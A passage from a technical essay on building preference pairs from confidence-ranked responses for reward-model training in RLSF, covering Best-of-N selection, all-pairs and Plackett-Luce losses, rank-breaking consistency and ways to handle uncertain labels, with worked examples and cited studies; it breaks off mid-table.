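For a given ranking, the four rules always give a pair the same label and differ only in which pairs the reward model learns from. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse how this choice affects learning when each set of candidates supplies one pair. They sample N responses and use the best as the chosen response, and either the worst or a random one of the rest as the rejected response. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison between two random responses.

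A larger N widens the gap between the scores of good and bad responses. Let F be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than a given response. That response wins a set of N only if the other N − 1 responses are no better, which has probability F^(N−1). In the simplest version of the analysis, the rejected response is a fresh random sample. Bradley-Terry training then gives each response a score equal to the log of how often it appears as chosen relative to how often it appears as rejected. If no single response is very common, this works out to approximately

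score = (N − 1) × log F + constant

A response at the 90th percentile has twice the F value of one at the 45th, so the gap between their scores is log 2 = 0.69 when N = 2, but 9 × log 2 = 6.24 when N = 10. The implied probability that the better response wins rises from 0.67 to 0.998. A wide gap makes learning easier, because the reward model's scores can both be off by a fair amount and still rank the responses correctly.

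Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores preserve the true order of the responses. When the rejected response comes from the same set as the chosen one, no such exact formula exists, but the learned scores approach those of a version with independent samples as N grows. They converge faster when the rejected response is the worst of the set than when it is chosen at random.

The disadvantage of a large N is that comparisons among ordinary responses become rare. A pair can consist of two below-median responses only if all N candidates are below the median. This happens in a quarter of sets when N = 2 and about one in 1,000 when N = 10. The reward model then learns a lot about how the best responses differ from the others but very little about how a poor response differs from a mediocre one.

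Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. It is high when possible reward models that differ on the test pairs also differ on the training pairs, because the training data can then be used to tell which model is better. It is low when such models match on nearly all the training pairs. In their analysis, the score gap grows in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially.

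They recommend a large N when labels are expensive, so that each labelled pair has a wide gap. When labels are cheap, they recommend using a small N and using the saved computation to build more pairs.

The first test used synthetic data with a known reward function. Larger values of N did better when there were few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs upwards N = 2 matched or beat all of them. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percent more accurate than N = 8.

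They then generated responses to real prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to choose the best and worst. Large sets again helped when pairs were few. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 responses per prompt gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses (32,768 against 16,384). Small sets caught up with large ones as the number of pairs grew but, unlike on synthetic data, never overtook them. Using the worst response as the rejected one worked better than using a random one when pairs were few and made little difference when there were many.

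Confidence labels are easy to produce, so the advice for easily produced labels applies. However, the analysis assumes a judge who always identifies the best response. If responses are judged by confidence, a larger set raises the confidence of the chosen response but not necessarily its chance of being correct. In the MATH500 test by Du and colleagues, picking the most confident of 16 solutions was only one point more accurate than taking a single solution.

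Using all pairs avoids much of the trade-off. If the ten responses are independent samples, any two form a random pair, so the 45 pairs cover the same range of comparisons as N = 2. They also need only ten generated responses, while 45 separate pairs would need 90. However, the 45 pairs are less informative than separate ones because they reuse responses. Pukdee and colleagues did not test using all pairs.

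With a fixed total of 10,000 responses, K = 10 responses per prompt gives 45,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts, while K = 4 gives 15,000 pairs from 2,500 prompts. K = 4 gives fewer pairs but more variety, and would be worth testing before settling on K = 10.

### Choosing the responses to compare

Pukdee and colleagues also recommend changing which responses go into the sets. In their analysis, the gap between two responses grows faster with N when more of the sampled responses fall between them in quality. For reasoning tasks, this means using a language model that can write decent solutions but still produces many that are nearly right. For safety, it means including many mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones.

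Pukdee and colleagues tested this on three datasets by making responses in a chosen quality range more or less common, with N = 4. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses helped most, and adding high-scoring ones was clearly harmful. On GSM8K, more high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy, while fewer medium-scoring ones raised it. They explain the GSM8K result, which seems to contradict the advice, by noting that the language model was already strong. Its typical scores were close to those of the correct solutions in the test and well above those of the incorrect ones. On general prompts, it helped to have fewer responses in the middle and upper range, where the originals were concentrated.

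For RLSF, this is a reason to be selective about prompts. If a model solves a problem almost every time or almost never, few pairs of its ten responses will contain one right answer and one wrong one.

### How far apart the two responses should be

Two studies tested the effect of the quality gap between the two responses in a pair. Both trained language models with DPO instead of training reward models, and used quality scores from another model instead of confidence.

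Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, began with the common practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 brought no steady improvement and often made the trained model worse. To find out why, they selected seven of the 200 responses to each prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs. They trained each of four starting models separately on each kind of pair, producing 84 trained models.

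The best pair was usually the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one two standard deviations below it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18 percent on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, about three points more than pairing the highest response with the lowest. Pairs with small gaps did much worse; pairing the responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave 34.63 percent. Xiao and colleagues suspect that pairing the highest with the lowest leads to overfitting, because it had the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pair whose loss they recorded. They recommend taking the chosen response from all the samples and using the worst of five random samples as the rejected one.

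This warning about the lowest-scoring response probably doesn't apply when K = 10. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 responses is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of ten is only about 1.5 below, which is closer to the mean than the position that worked best.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *AIR* that moderate gaps worked better than small or large ones. They had a language model score responses from 0 to 9, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with different score gaps. Averaged over six benchmarks, training on pairs with a gap of two or three scored 1.29 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of one, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of four or more.

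The quality of the chosen response mattered even more. With the distribution of gaps held the same, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. He and colleagues also found that pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model beat using only its own by 2.56 points. RLSF uses only the model's own responses, since another model's responses would not show how the model's own answers differ in confidence.

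These results apply most directly to the DPO variant of RLSF. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response, so a bad chosen response is a bad example for the model to learn from. A reward model only has to rank the two responses, so it can learn something even from two poor ones. The numbers in the two studies also don't apply to confidence, so they don't show whether the gap of 0.75 between A and D is too wide or the gap of 0.05 between B and C is too narrow. Whether to drop or down-weight pairs with a small confidence gap depends on how reliable their labels are.

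### Which rule to use

Using all pairs is the best default for training a reward model on ten responses. It did well in the human-ranked comparison once the data was clean, and it is the only rule that both compares the middle responses with each other and separates them from the start. It also limits the damage from one confident mistake. If the most confident response is wrong, it is the chosen response in 9 of 45 pairs, compared with 9 of 17 when only the top and bottom responses are paired with the rest. Putting all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch avoids most of the extra computation of training on so many pairs.

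Using all pairs of ten responses gives 45 labels, but these come from only ten confidence values, so they are much less informative than 45 independent judgements. One badly measured confidence value can affect nine of the labels.

Pairing the top and bottom responses with the rest makes sense if confidence identifies the best and worst responses fairly well but orders the middle ones almost at random, because the pairs left out are then mostly noise. This is easy to check for a given model on questions with known answers, by counting how many of the correct-incorrect pairs under each rule have the right label.

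Pairing the best response with the worst is the simplest choice for DPO, and the findings of Pukdee and colleagues support it when the number of pairs is limited. It gives every prompt the same weight and uses the widest confidence gap available. But it leaves eight of the ten generated responses unused, and if the top-ranked answer is wrong, the prompt's only pair trains the model towards a wrong answer.

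The neighbour rule has little to recommend it. It relies on the closest comparisons, it barely changes the scores of middle-ranked responses at first, and when answers are simply right or wrong, its labels are about as often false as true.

### Ties and duplicate answers

If two responses have equal confidence, there is no reason to prefer either, so the pair should be left out or labelled one half. Exact ties are common with agreement scores. They are easy to miss in code because many sorting functions keep tied items in their original order. With chain-of-thought decoding, that order may run from the most likely first token to the least likely. Pairs built directly from the sorted list would then train the reward model to give higher scores to responses with likelier first tokens.

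Ties affect the rules differently. Suppose B and C both had confidence 0.60. The all-pairs rule would lose one of its six pairs, and the rule that pairs the top and bottom responses with the rest would lose none. The neighbour rule would keep only A > B and C > D, which don't imply that A ranks above C or that B ranks above D. A tie for first place is a problem for the best-against-worst rule, but pairing both tied responses with the worst one solves it.

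A second copy of the same text only doubles the weight of every comparison it appears in, which is another reason to remove exact duplicates before ranking. Responses that reach the same answer in different words are harder to deal with. In the example of 17 × 6, with six responses ending in 102, three in 96 and one in 112, 18 of the 45 pairs have the same answer on both sides. There are three ways to handle them:

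- Keep them. This follows the argument of van Niekerk and colleagues that higher confidence is a sign of better reasoning, even when the answer is the same. The experiment in which Du and colleagues got better results from the least confident correct solutions is evidence against it.
- Drop them, which leaves 27 pairs. The most common answer still has a large influence, since 24 of the 27 pairs include a response ending in 102.
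- Keep only the most confident response for each answer. This leaves three responses and three pairs, so every answer has equal weight, but most of the data goes unused.

Dropping pairs in which both responses give the same answer is the safest option for a reward model that should recognise correct answers, because these pairs contain no information about which answer is correct. Equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 have to count as the same answer. Prompts on which all ten responses agree will then produce no pairs. The training data will come only from prompts on which the model gives conflicting answers, so any estimate of label accuracy should use such prompts.

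## Computing the loss over all pairs of a prompt

Using all pairs turns ten responses into 45 comparisons of the same ten texts. The standard way to combine them comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained on human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, average the Bradley-Terry loss over the pairs of each prompt:

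loss for one prompt = 1 / (K(K − 1)/2) × Σ −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), summed over all its pairs

The loss for a batch is the average over its prompts. A prompt with K responses has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, often written "K choose 2", and dividing the sum of its pair losses by this number gives every prompt the same weight. OpenAI needed this because its prompts had between 4 and 9 responses, and so between 6 and 36 pairs. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts with more responses would otherwise contribute more to the loss. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

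In RLSF every prompt starts with ten responses, so the factor is always 1/45 and does not affect the balance between prompts. The choice of factor matters once some pairs are dropped. Suppose nine of ten responses to one prompt agree on the answer, while the responses to another split six, three and one. Dropping the same-answer pairs leaves 9 pairs for the first prompt and 27 for the second. Dividing by the number of remaining pairs gives the two prompts equal weight, so each pair from the first counts three times as much as one from the second. But all nine pairs include the one dissenting response, so a single bad confidence value could mislabel them all. Dividing by 45 throughout is more cautious, because it gives the first prompt a third of the second's weight.

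### Why OpenAI stopped shuffling the pairs

OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank responses because this produced comparisons faster than showing them two responses at a time. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element, so that the model's weights changed only after all of them had contributed to the loss. This stopped the overfitting and gave much better accuracy and loss on validation data.

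They attribute this to shuffling, which repeats the responses. Each of K responses appears in K − 1 pairs. If those pairs end up in different batches, the response contributes to K − 1 separate updates in one pass. With ten responses, this is much like training on the same text nine times. This reward model was sensitive to repetition. Even with the pairs grouped by prompt, training for several passes quickly made its validation loss worse, so OpenAI stopped after one.

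Repeating a response across batches could be harmful. Suppose response A wins its first comparison and the update raises its score. When A appears in a later batch, the reward model can get the pair right because it has memorised A's text, without having learned anything about what makes a response good. Grouping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch removes this shortcut within a single pass over the data, because the model processes each response only once.

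Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Grouping the pairs may also have changed more than the repetition. It balanced the weight of prompts with different numbers of responses and probably put many more pairs into each update, and any of these changes could have helped.

Putting related examples in the same batch could in principle make training less stable, since the examples are no longer independent. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong preferences are, provides later, indirect evidence. It also needs to keep related comparisons together, and doing so had little effect on performance in its tests. This suggests that grouping is harmless, but it isn't evidence that shuffling comparisons across batches hurts training.

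Grouping a prompt's pairs takes no extra compute, so there is little reason to wait for better evidence before doing it. The number of training passes is worth checking for each dataset, using validation prompts that are not in the training set. Splitting the data by pair instead will put the same responses in both sets, and a reward model that has memorised them will look accurate. OpenAI went further and split its data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both sets.

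### Scoring each response once

Grouping also makes training much cheaper. A response's score doesn't depend on what it is compared with, so the reward model can score each response once and use the result in every pair. In outline, one training step looks like this:

```
for each prompt in the batch:
    sort its K responses from most to least confident
    r = reward model's scores for the K responses
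    diff[i, j] = r[i] - r[j]                 # K × K matrix
    pairs = all (i, j) with i < j, except ties and same-answer pairs
    if there are any pairs:
        prompt_loss = mean of -log_sigmoid(diff[i, j]) over pairs
batch_loss = mean of the prompt losses
update the reward model once
```

The code needs only the half of the matrix above the diagonal, where the row's response ranks higher than the column's. A library's log-sigmoid function is safer than computing σ and then taking its logarithm, because σ can round to zero for a badly misordered pair, which makes the loss infinite.

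With K = 10, scoring each response once means scoring 10 sequences per prompt. Processing the 45 pairs separately would mean scoring 90, because each pair has two responses. In general the saving is a factor of K − 1. When each response is scored once, only the subtractions and logarithms grow quadratically, and they take almost no time, so the quadratic growth in pairs that Ding and colleagues list as a drawback matters little here. Many of the pairs are still redundant, as they also point out, so accuracy may not improve in proportion to the number of pairs.

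OpenAI used batches of 64 prompts, which held up to 2,304 comparisons. The same batch size with ten responses per prompt gives 2,880 pairs from 640 responses.

Memory can run out because the usual implementation stores the network's intermediate results for all ten responses until it has computed the loss. One solution is to score the responses without storing these results, calculate how the loss changes with each score, and then run the responses through the network again one at a time to compute the update. This takes 20 forward passes per prompt, still far fewer than the 90 needed to process each pair separately.

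### A worked example

The four responses from the previous section are ranked A, B, C, D by confidence. Suppose that partway through training the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.5, which puts B and C in the wrong order.

| Pair | Difference in scores | Probability that the chosen response wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A > B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| A > C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| A > D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.201 |
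| B > C | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.854 |
| B > D | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| C > D | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.241 |

The six losses add up to 2.682, so their average is 2.682 / 6 = 0.447, which is the loss for the prompt. If all four scores were equal, the loss for the prompt would be 0.693. The misordered pair, B > C, accounts for almost a third of the total. The next largest loss comes from A > C, which the reward model orders correctly but only by a small margin.

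### The gradient for one response

For a single pair, let P be the probability that the chosen response wins according to the current scores. The gradient of the pair's loss, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), is −(1 − P) for the chosen response's score and +(1 − P) for the rejected one's. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount.

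A response takes part in K − 1 pairs, and its gradient is the sum of these terms divided by the number of pairs. In a pair that it wins, its term is its predicted probability of winning minus 1. In a pair that it loses, the term is just its predicted probability of winning. Adding these up gives a simple result:

gradient for a response = (expected wins − actual wins) / (K(K − 1)/2)

A response's expected wins are the sum of its predicted probabilities of beating each of the other responses. If it wins more often than expected, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is negative, so gradient descent raises the score.

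| Response | Actual wins | Expected wins | Gradient | Gradient if all scores were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.99 | −0.168 | −0.250 |
| B | 2 | 1.53 | −0.078 | −0.083 |
| C | 1 | 1.81 | +0.135 | +0.083 |
| D | 0 | 0.67 | +0.111 | +0.250 |

Training lowers C's score more than D's, even though D ranks lower, because C's score is too high for its rank and D's is already well below the others.

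The four gradients add up to zero because every pair pushes one score up and another down by the same amount, so the loss doesn't determine the zero point of the scores. After training, OpenAI added a constant to all scores so that responses written by its contractors averaged 0. RLSF has no human-written responses, but choosing the constant so that a fixed set of the model's own responses averages 0 would also work.

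When all scores are equal, every response has a predicted probability of 0.5 in each pair, and the gradient depends only on rank. For the response in place k it is

(2k − K − 1) / (K(K − 1))

With K = 10, this runs from −0.100 for the most confident response through −0.011 for the fifth to +0.100 for the least confident.

The loss depends on the order of the confidences but not on the sizes of the gaps between them. B and C have confidences of 0.60 and 0.55, while A and D have 0.85 and 0.10, yet the loss initially pushes the rewards apart equally hard for B > C and A > D. If the four confidences were 0.603, 0.602, 0.601 and 0.600, the gradients would be the same. Margins and soft labels are two ways to make the loss depend on the gap sizes.

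### The Plackett-Luce loss

Another approach trains on the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the best response is picked first, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, a response's chance of being picked is its strength, again exp(r), divided by the total strength of the remaining responses. With two responses there is only one choice, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

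The scores 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.5 correspond to strengths of 2.72, 1.65, 2.23 and 0.61. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is therefore

2.72/7.20 × 1.65/4.48 × 2.23/2.83 = 0.378 × 0.368 × 0.786 = 0.109

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 2.21. It is much larger than 0.447 because it measures how improbable the whole ranking is, while 0.447 is an average over pairs. If all four scores were equal, the 24 possible rankings would be equally likely, and the loss would be log 24 = 3.18.

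Lambert's book cites the Starling models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, as early examples of training with this loss. The loss requires only one score per response, so it takes about as much compute as the all-pairs loss.

The two losses distribute their gradients differently across the responses. The table compares these gradients when all scores are equal, with the Plackett-Luce gradients divided by three, the number of choices in the ranking.

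| Response | All pairs | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| B | −0.083 | −0.139 |
| C | +0.083 | +0.028 |
| D | +0.250 | +0.361 |

The all-pairs loss pushes the top and bottom responses equally hard. Plackett-Luce pushes the bottom one hardest, because D is passed over in three choices, whereas A takes part only in the first. With ten responses, the downward push on the last is more than twice the upward push on the first. This could be a weakness with confidence rankings, since a response can come last just because the search found its answer in the wrong place.

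Plackett-Luce also needs a complete ranking. With the all-pairs loss, you can remove a tie or a pair with the same answer on both sides by leaving out one entry in the matrix, but removing a single comparison from a chain of choices is not as simple. The entire ranking also has to fit in one batch, so *ResponseRank* includes a packing procedure that places the largest groups first and splits those that are too big.

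### Lists and pairs in experiments

Experiments don't clearly favour either loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that Lee, Yi and Oh proved that Plackett-Luce can learn more from each ranking as rankings get longer. But in their experiments, splitting the same rankings into pairs and training with a Bradley-Terry loss was faster and worked better.

A longer ranking isn't always better either. *Beyond Pairwise: Empowering LLM Alignment With Ranked Choice Modeling* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on rankings, without a reward model. With five responses per prompt, using only the top two places worked better than using the full ranking. One suggested reason is that training on more places depends more on good data. That is a concern for confidence rankings too, especially if the order of the middle responses is mostly noise.

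The largest reported advantage for lists comes from a very different kind of reward model. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to act as a judge. It reads a written principle, such as a preference for concise answers, along with a prompt and a list of responses, then writes its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding judgements that agreed with a consensus of four stronger language models. The training set had about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

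To see what the lists contributed, they converted the same data to pairs and trained again. The table shows how often each version ordered two responses correctly on RABench, their own benchmark.

| Judge | Chat | Code | Safety | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (Qwen3-8B) | 71.7% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 66.6% | 71.3% |
| Trained on pairs | 74.4% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% | 73.2% |
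| Trained on lists | 81.6% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% | 81.9% |

Training on lists improved overall accuracy by 10.6 points, while training on pairs improved it by only 1.9. Training on pairs made almost no difference on code.

This is not evidence against splitting rankings into pairs for a Bradley-Terry reward model. The judge sees all the responses in a list together, so converting the data to pairs removes most of the context for each judgement. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately in either case, and only the calculation on those scores changes. The judge's training signal also used the gaps between reference scores to penalise large mistakes more than small ones, and a plain ranking by confidence doesn't include those gaps. When Yu and colleagues kept the lists but rewarded only exact matches, accuracy fell to 78.2 percent.

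### When pairs recover the true scores

Splitting a ranking into pairs, which statisticians call rank breaking, produces pairs that depend on each other. If a ranking places A above B and B above C, it must also place A above C, so the third pair adds no information. The all-pairs loss still treats the three as independent results, so it isn't obvious that its estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true scores as the number of rankings grows.

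The all-pairs loss is consistent for complete rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model. In that model, the probability that A ranks above B is A's share of their combined strength, no matter which other responses are in the ranking. Every pair taken alone therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) shows that the all-pairs method yields scores for which each item's average rank matches its expected rank. The gradient is zero under this condition because a response's number of wins determines its rank.

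Ignoring the dependence between pairs makes the estimates somewhat less precise. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, for linear reward models, the all-pairs loss and the full Plackett-Luce loss both converge, but that the Plackett-Luce loss makes better use of large datasets. The difference may be small, since in simulations by Han and Xu the all-pairs estimates varied only slightly more than those from the full ranking.

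The choice of pairs matters more. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) gives an exact condition for consistency under Plackett-Luce. A rule that compares the item in a given place with any item below it must compare that item with every item below it and weight those comparisons equally. Of the four rules in the previous section, only all pairs satisfies this for rankings of four or more items. The neighbour rule compares first place with second but not third. Pairing the top and bottom with the rest compares second place with last but not third.

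To see what goes wrong, suppose A has strength 2 and B and C each have strength 1, so A should beat B two times in three. With B and C fixed at 1, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited random rankings of the three would estimate A's strength as follows.

| Pairs used | How often A beats B in those pairs | Estimated strength of A |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66.7% | 2.00 |
| Neighbours only | 62.5% | 1.67 |
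| Best against worst | 75.0% | 3.00 |

The error arises because the rule chooses pairs by rank, which depends on the result. The strongest item is especially likely to finish first when it is far ahead, so comparing only the first and last items exaggerates its lead, while comparing only neighbours understates it. All three rules still put A first in this example. That may be enough if the reward model only has to rank responses, but PPO also uses the differences between scores.

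Partial rankings can cause the same kind of error even when every available pair is used. Suppose each ranking shows only which item came last. Each ranking then gives two pairs, one for each item that beat the last one. In the example, A would win 71.4 percent of its comparisons with B, so its estimated strength would be 2.5. If each ranking showed only the winner, the estimate would be correct.

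*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) studies how to fix this. The method finds items that every other item is known to rank either above or below. It compares each of these items with everything below it, gives those comparisons equal weight, and discards the remaining pairs. For a partial ranking of six items, the usual approach might extract 13 pairs and treat them all alike, while this method would use fewer pairs but converge on the true scores.

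With confidence rankings, dropping pairs whose responses give the same answer does not distort the remaining pairs, because the choice depends on the content of the responses and not on which one ranked higher. Dropping pairs because their confidences are close can distort the remaining pairs, since that choice depends on the result of the comparison.

### Confidence rankings are not random

All these results assume that rankings are random. In Khetan and Oh's version of the model, each item has a true score, and each ranker sees that score plus random noise. A weaker item therefore sometimes beats a stronger one, and we can infer the difference between their scores from how often this happens. If A beats B two times in three, the difference is log 2 ≈ 0.69, but if A always beats B, we can tell only that the difference is large.

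OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, so a second person would often have ranked the same responses differently. Ranking those responses by model confidence gives the same order every time.

With a fixed ranking, no finite set of scores minimises the loss. Zhao and Xia show that a finite solution exists only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. In the ranking A, B, C, D, item D never beats anything, so no chain of wins starts from it. Widening the gaps between the scores can always lower the loss further. The gradient for A's score is never zero at finite scores, because A has three actual wins and its expected wins approach three but never reach it.

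In practice, the gaps between scores are limited because a reward model can't set each score freely. One network scores the responses to all prompts, and a feature that goes with high confidence on one prompt may go with low confidence on another. For example, suppose responses with worked solutions have higher confidence than direct guesses on 80 percent of prompts. If the network could detect no other differences between responses, the gap between the two types would settle at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The randomness that the theorems require would then come from differences between prompts rather than from repeated rankings of the same responses. But a large network can also learn to recognise individual responses and keep widening the gaps on its training data, which is another reason to limit the number of passes.

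Very wide gaps also make the scores fragile. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports Xu and Kankanhalli's result that when preferences are almost certain, small changes in one comparison can have large effects on others. Suppose A and C each beat B with probability 0.99. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A and C equal scores. If A's probability of beating B rises to 0.999, the model's probability that A beats C jumps from 0.50 to 0.91. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive to this than Bradley-Terry, but it is still affected. Hard confidence labels put every pair in this range, because they treat the more confident response as certain to be better.

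## Allowing for labels that are uncertain

A hard label records only which response won. In the running example, where A, B, C and D have confidences of 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, hard labels present B > C (a gap of 0.05) as just as certain as A > D (a gap of 0.75). Slightly different phrasing might well have reversed the order of B and C, but almost certainly not that of A and D.

### Hard labels set no limit on the scores

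No finite scores minimise the loss for a single fixed ranking, though conflicts between prompts can stop the scores from growing without limit. Confidence labels are unusual in having no such conflicts, because the more confident response is preferred in every pair. Any increasing function of confidence therefore orders every pair in the dataset correctly. Multiplying such scores by ten widens the gap and lowers the loss on every pair. The table shows the loss over the six pairs when each response's score is a multiple of its confidence.

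| Score | Average loss | Share of the loss from B > C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × confidence | 0.526 | 21% |
| 10 × confidence | 0.103 | 76% |
| 100 × confidence | 0.001 | over 99% |

The loss keeps falling towards zero without reaching it. Disagreements between annotators normally stop this fall when the labels come from humans. With confidence labels, the only limits are the length of training, any penalty on the scores, and how well the network can predict confidence from the text. A reward model that starts from the same language model may predict confidence quite well.

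As the scores grow, training also concentrates on the closest pair, whose label is probably the least reliable. When the scores are ten times the confidences, that pair, B > C, already accounts for three-quarters of the loss.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how much damage one uncertain label can do. In its example, the first of three options has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73. The loss is lowest when the winner's score is infinitely far above the loser's, so 27 percent of the time the third option ends up infinitely far ahead of the first. Every confidence label resembles that single comparison, since measuring the model's confidence again would give the same result.

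Wide score gaps matter because PPO uses the size of the scores. In the same paper's analysis, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(λ × score) and then rescales, where a larger λ allows a bigger departure from the starting model. With λ = 1, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies B's probability relative to C's by 1.6, and a gap of 5 multiplies it by 148. These are the score gaps in the last two rows of the table, and both come from a confidence gap of 0.05.

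### Five changes to the loss

In the table below, g is the confidence gap between the two responses in a pair, and Δ is the chosen response's reward score minus the rejected response's.

| Treatment | Loss for one pair | A > D (g = 0.75) | B > C (g = 0.05) | Finite minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −log σ(Δ) | full weight | full weight | No |
| Threshold of 0.1 | −log σ(Δ) if g ≥ 0.1, otherwise 0 | full weight | dropped | No |
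| Label smoothing, e = 0.01 | −(1 − e) log σ(Δ) − e log σ(−Δ) | target 0.99 | target 0.99 | Yes |
| Soft label, q = σ(g/0.1) | −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ) | target 0.999 | target 0.62 | Yes |
| Margin, m = 4g | −log σ(Δ − m) | margin 3.0 | margin 0.2 | No |
| Weight, w = g / average g | −w log σ(Δ) | weight 1.96 | weight 0.13 | No |

The settings are illustrative. The experiments below tested margins and weights on human labels, a threshold on labels that a reward model produced for its own training, and soft labels that a reward model revised during training. None used a language model's confidence in its own answers. The analysis of label smoothing and the soft labels σ(g/0.1) comes from their formulas, not from experiments.

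### Dropping close pairs

A threshold of 0.1 removes B > C and keeps the other five pairs. A threshold of 0.4 keeps only A > D, B > D and C > D, so the reward model learns that D is the worst response and nothing about the order of the others. The remaining pairs still have hard labels, so their scores can grow without limit. A pair just above the threshold counts as much as A > D.

A fixed threshold on the confidence gap drops a different share of pairs for each language model. An overconfident model might give nearly all its answers a confidence above 0.95, so a threshold of 0.1 would leave almost no pairs. Dropping a fixed share, such as the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, avoids this problem. CRew-DPO kept only the pairs with the largest confidence gaps, and the resulting model solved more MATH500 problems than one trained on random pairs, but the labels came from an answer key.

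Datasets with human labels often leave out close calls too. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a scale from slightly better to much better. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which annotators differed most, along with pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which made up 22 percent of the samples. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the rise came from removing outlying annotations, and dropping the near-ties added the last 0.03. When model confidence supplies the label, there are no annotators to disagree, so the only one of these warning signs available is a small gap in confidence.

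*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test, because its reward model labels its own training data. The model first trains on 15 percent of a human-labelled dataset, then estimates the probability that each remaining response is good. If enough pairs have one response above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, it trains on those pairs. Otherwise, it trains on pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3. The cycle repeats until too few pairs meet either criterion.

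This raised accuracy by an average of 7.88 percentage points across four datasets and three language models, to 69.8 percent. Reward models trained on all the human labels averaged 70.1 percent, and the self-trained models were more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons. The gains ranged from about 12 points for Llama 3 8B on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations to under 2 points for the same model on Stack Overflow questions.

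These figures measure the whole cycle, so they don't show how much the thresholds contributed. The first threshold is also loose, since it accepts a pair with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. The human labels at the start may matter more than the thresholds. The reward model was trained on some human preferences before it labelled anything, whereas RLSF starts from confidence alone. Adding a small set of checked pairs to the confidence-labelled data would bring RLSF closer to the conditions in which self-labelling worked.

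### Taking a second look at close pairs

Another option is to have a judge model compare the two responses directly when their confidences are close. The judge's confidence in its verdict can then show whether the verdict is worth using. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, ask a language model to answer A or B and measure the margin between the two log-probabilities:

verdict margin = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

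A margin of 0 means the judge assigns both verdicts equal probability, and a margin of 5 means it assigns one verdict 148 times the probability of the other. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, accuracy rose steadily with the margin on three preference datasets covering general conversation, code and mathematics.

Deciding which labels to trust means comparing pairs from different prompts, so this pooled result is the right evidence, unlike the pooled correlations for answer confidence.

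CAMEL does extra computation only when the margin is below 5. The judge then writes out a comparison and gives a second verdict. Otherwise, its first verdict stands. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks for reward models.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
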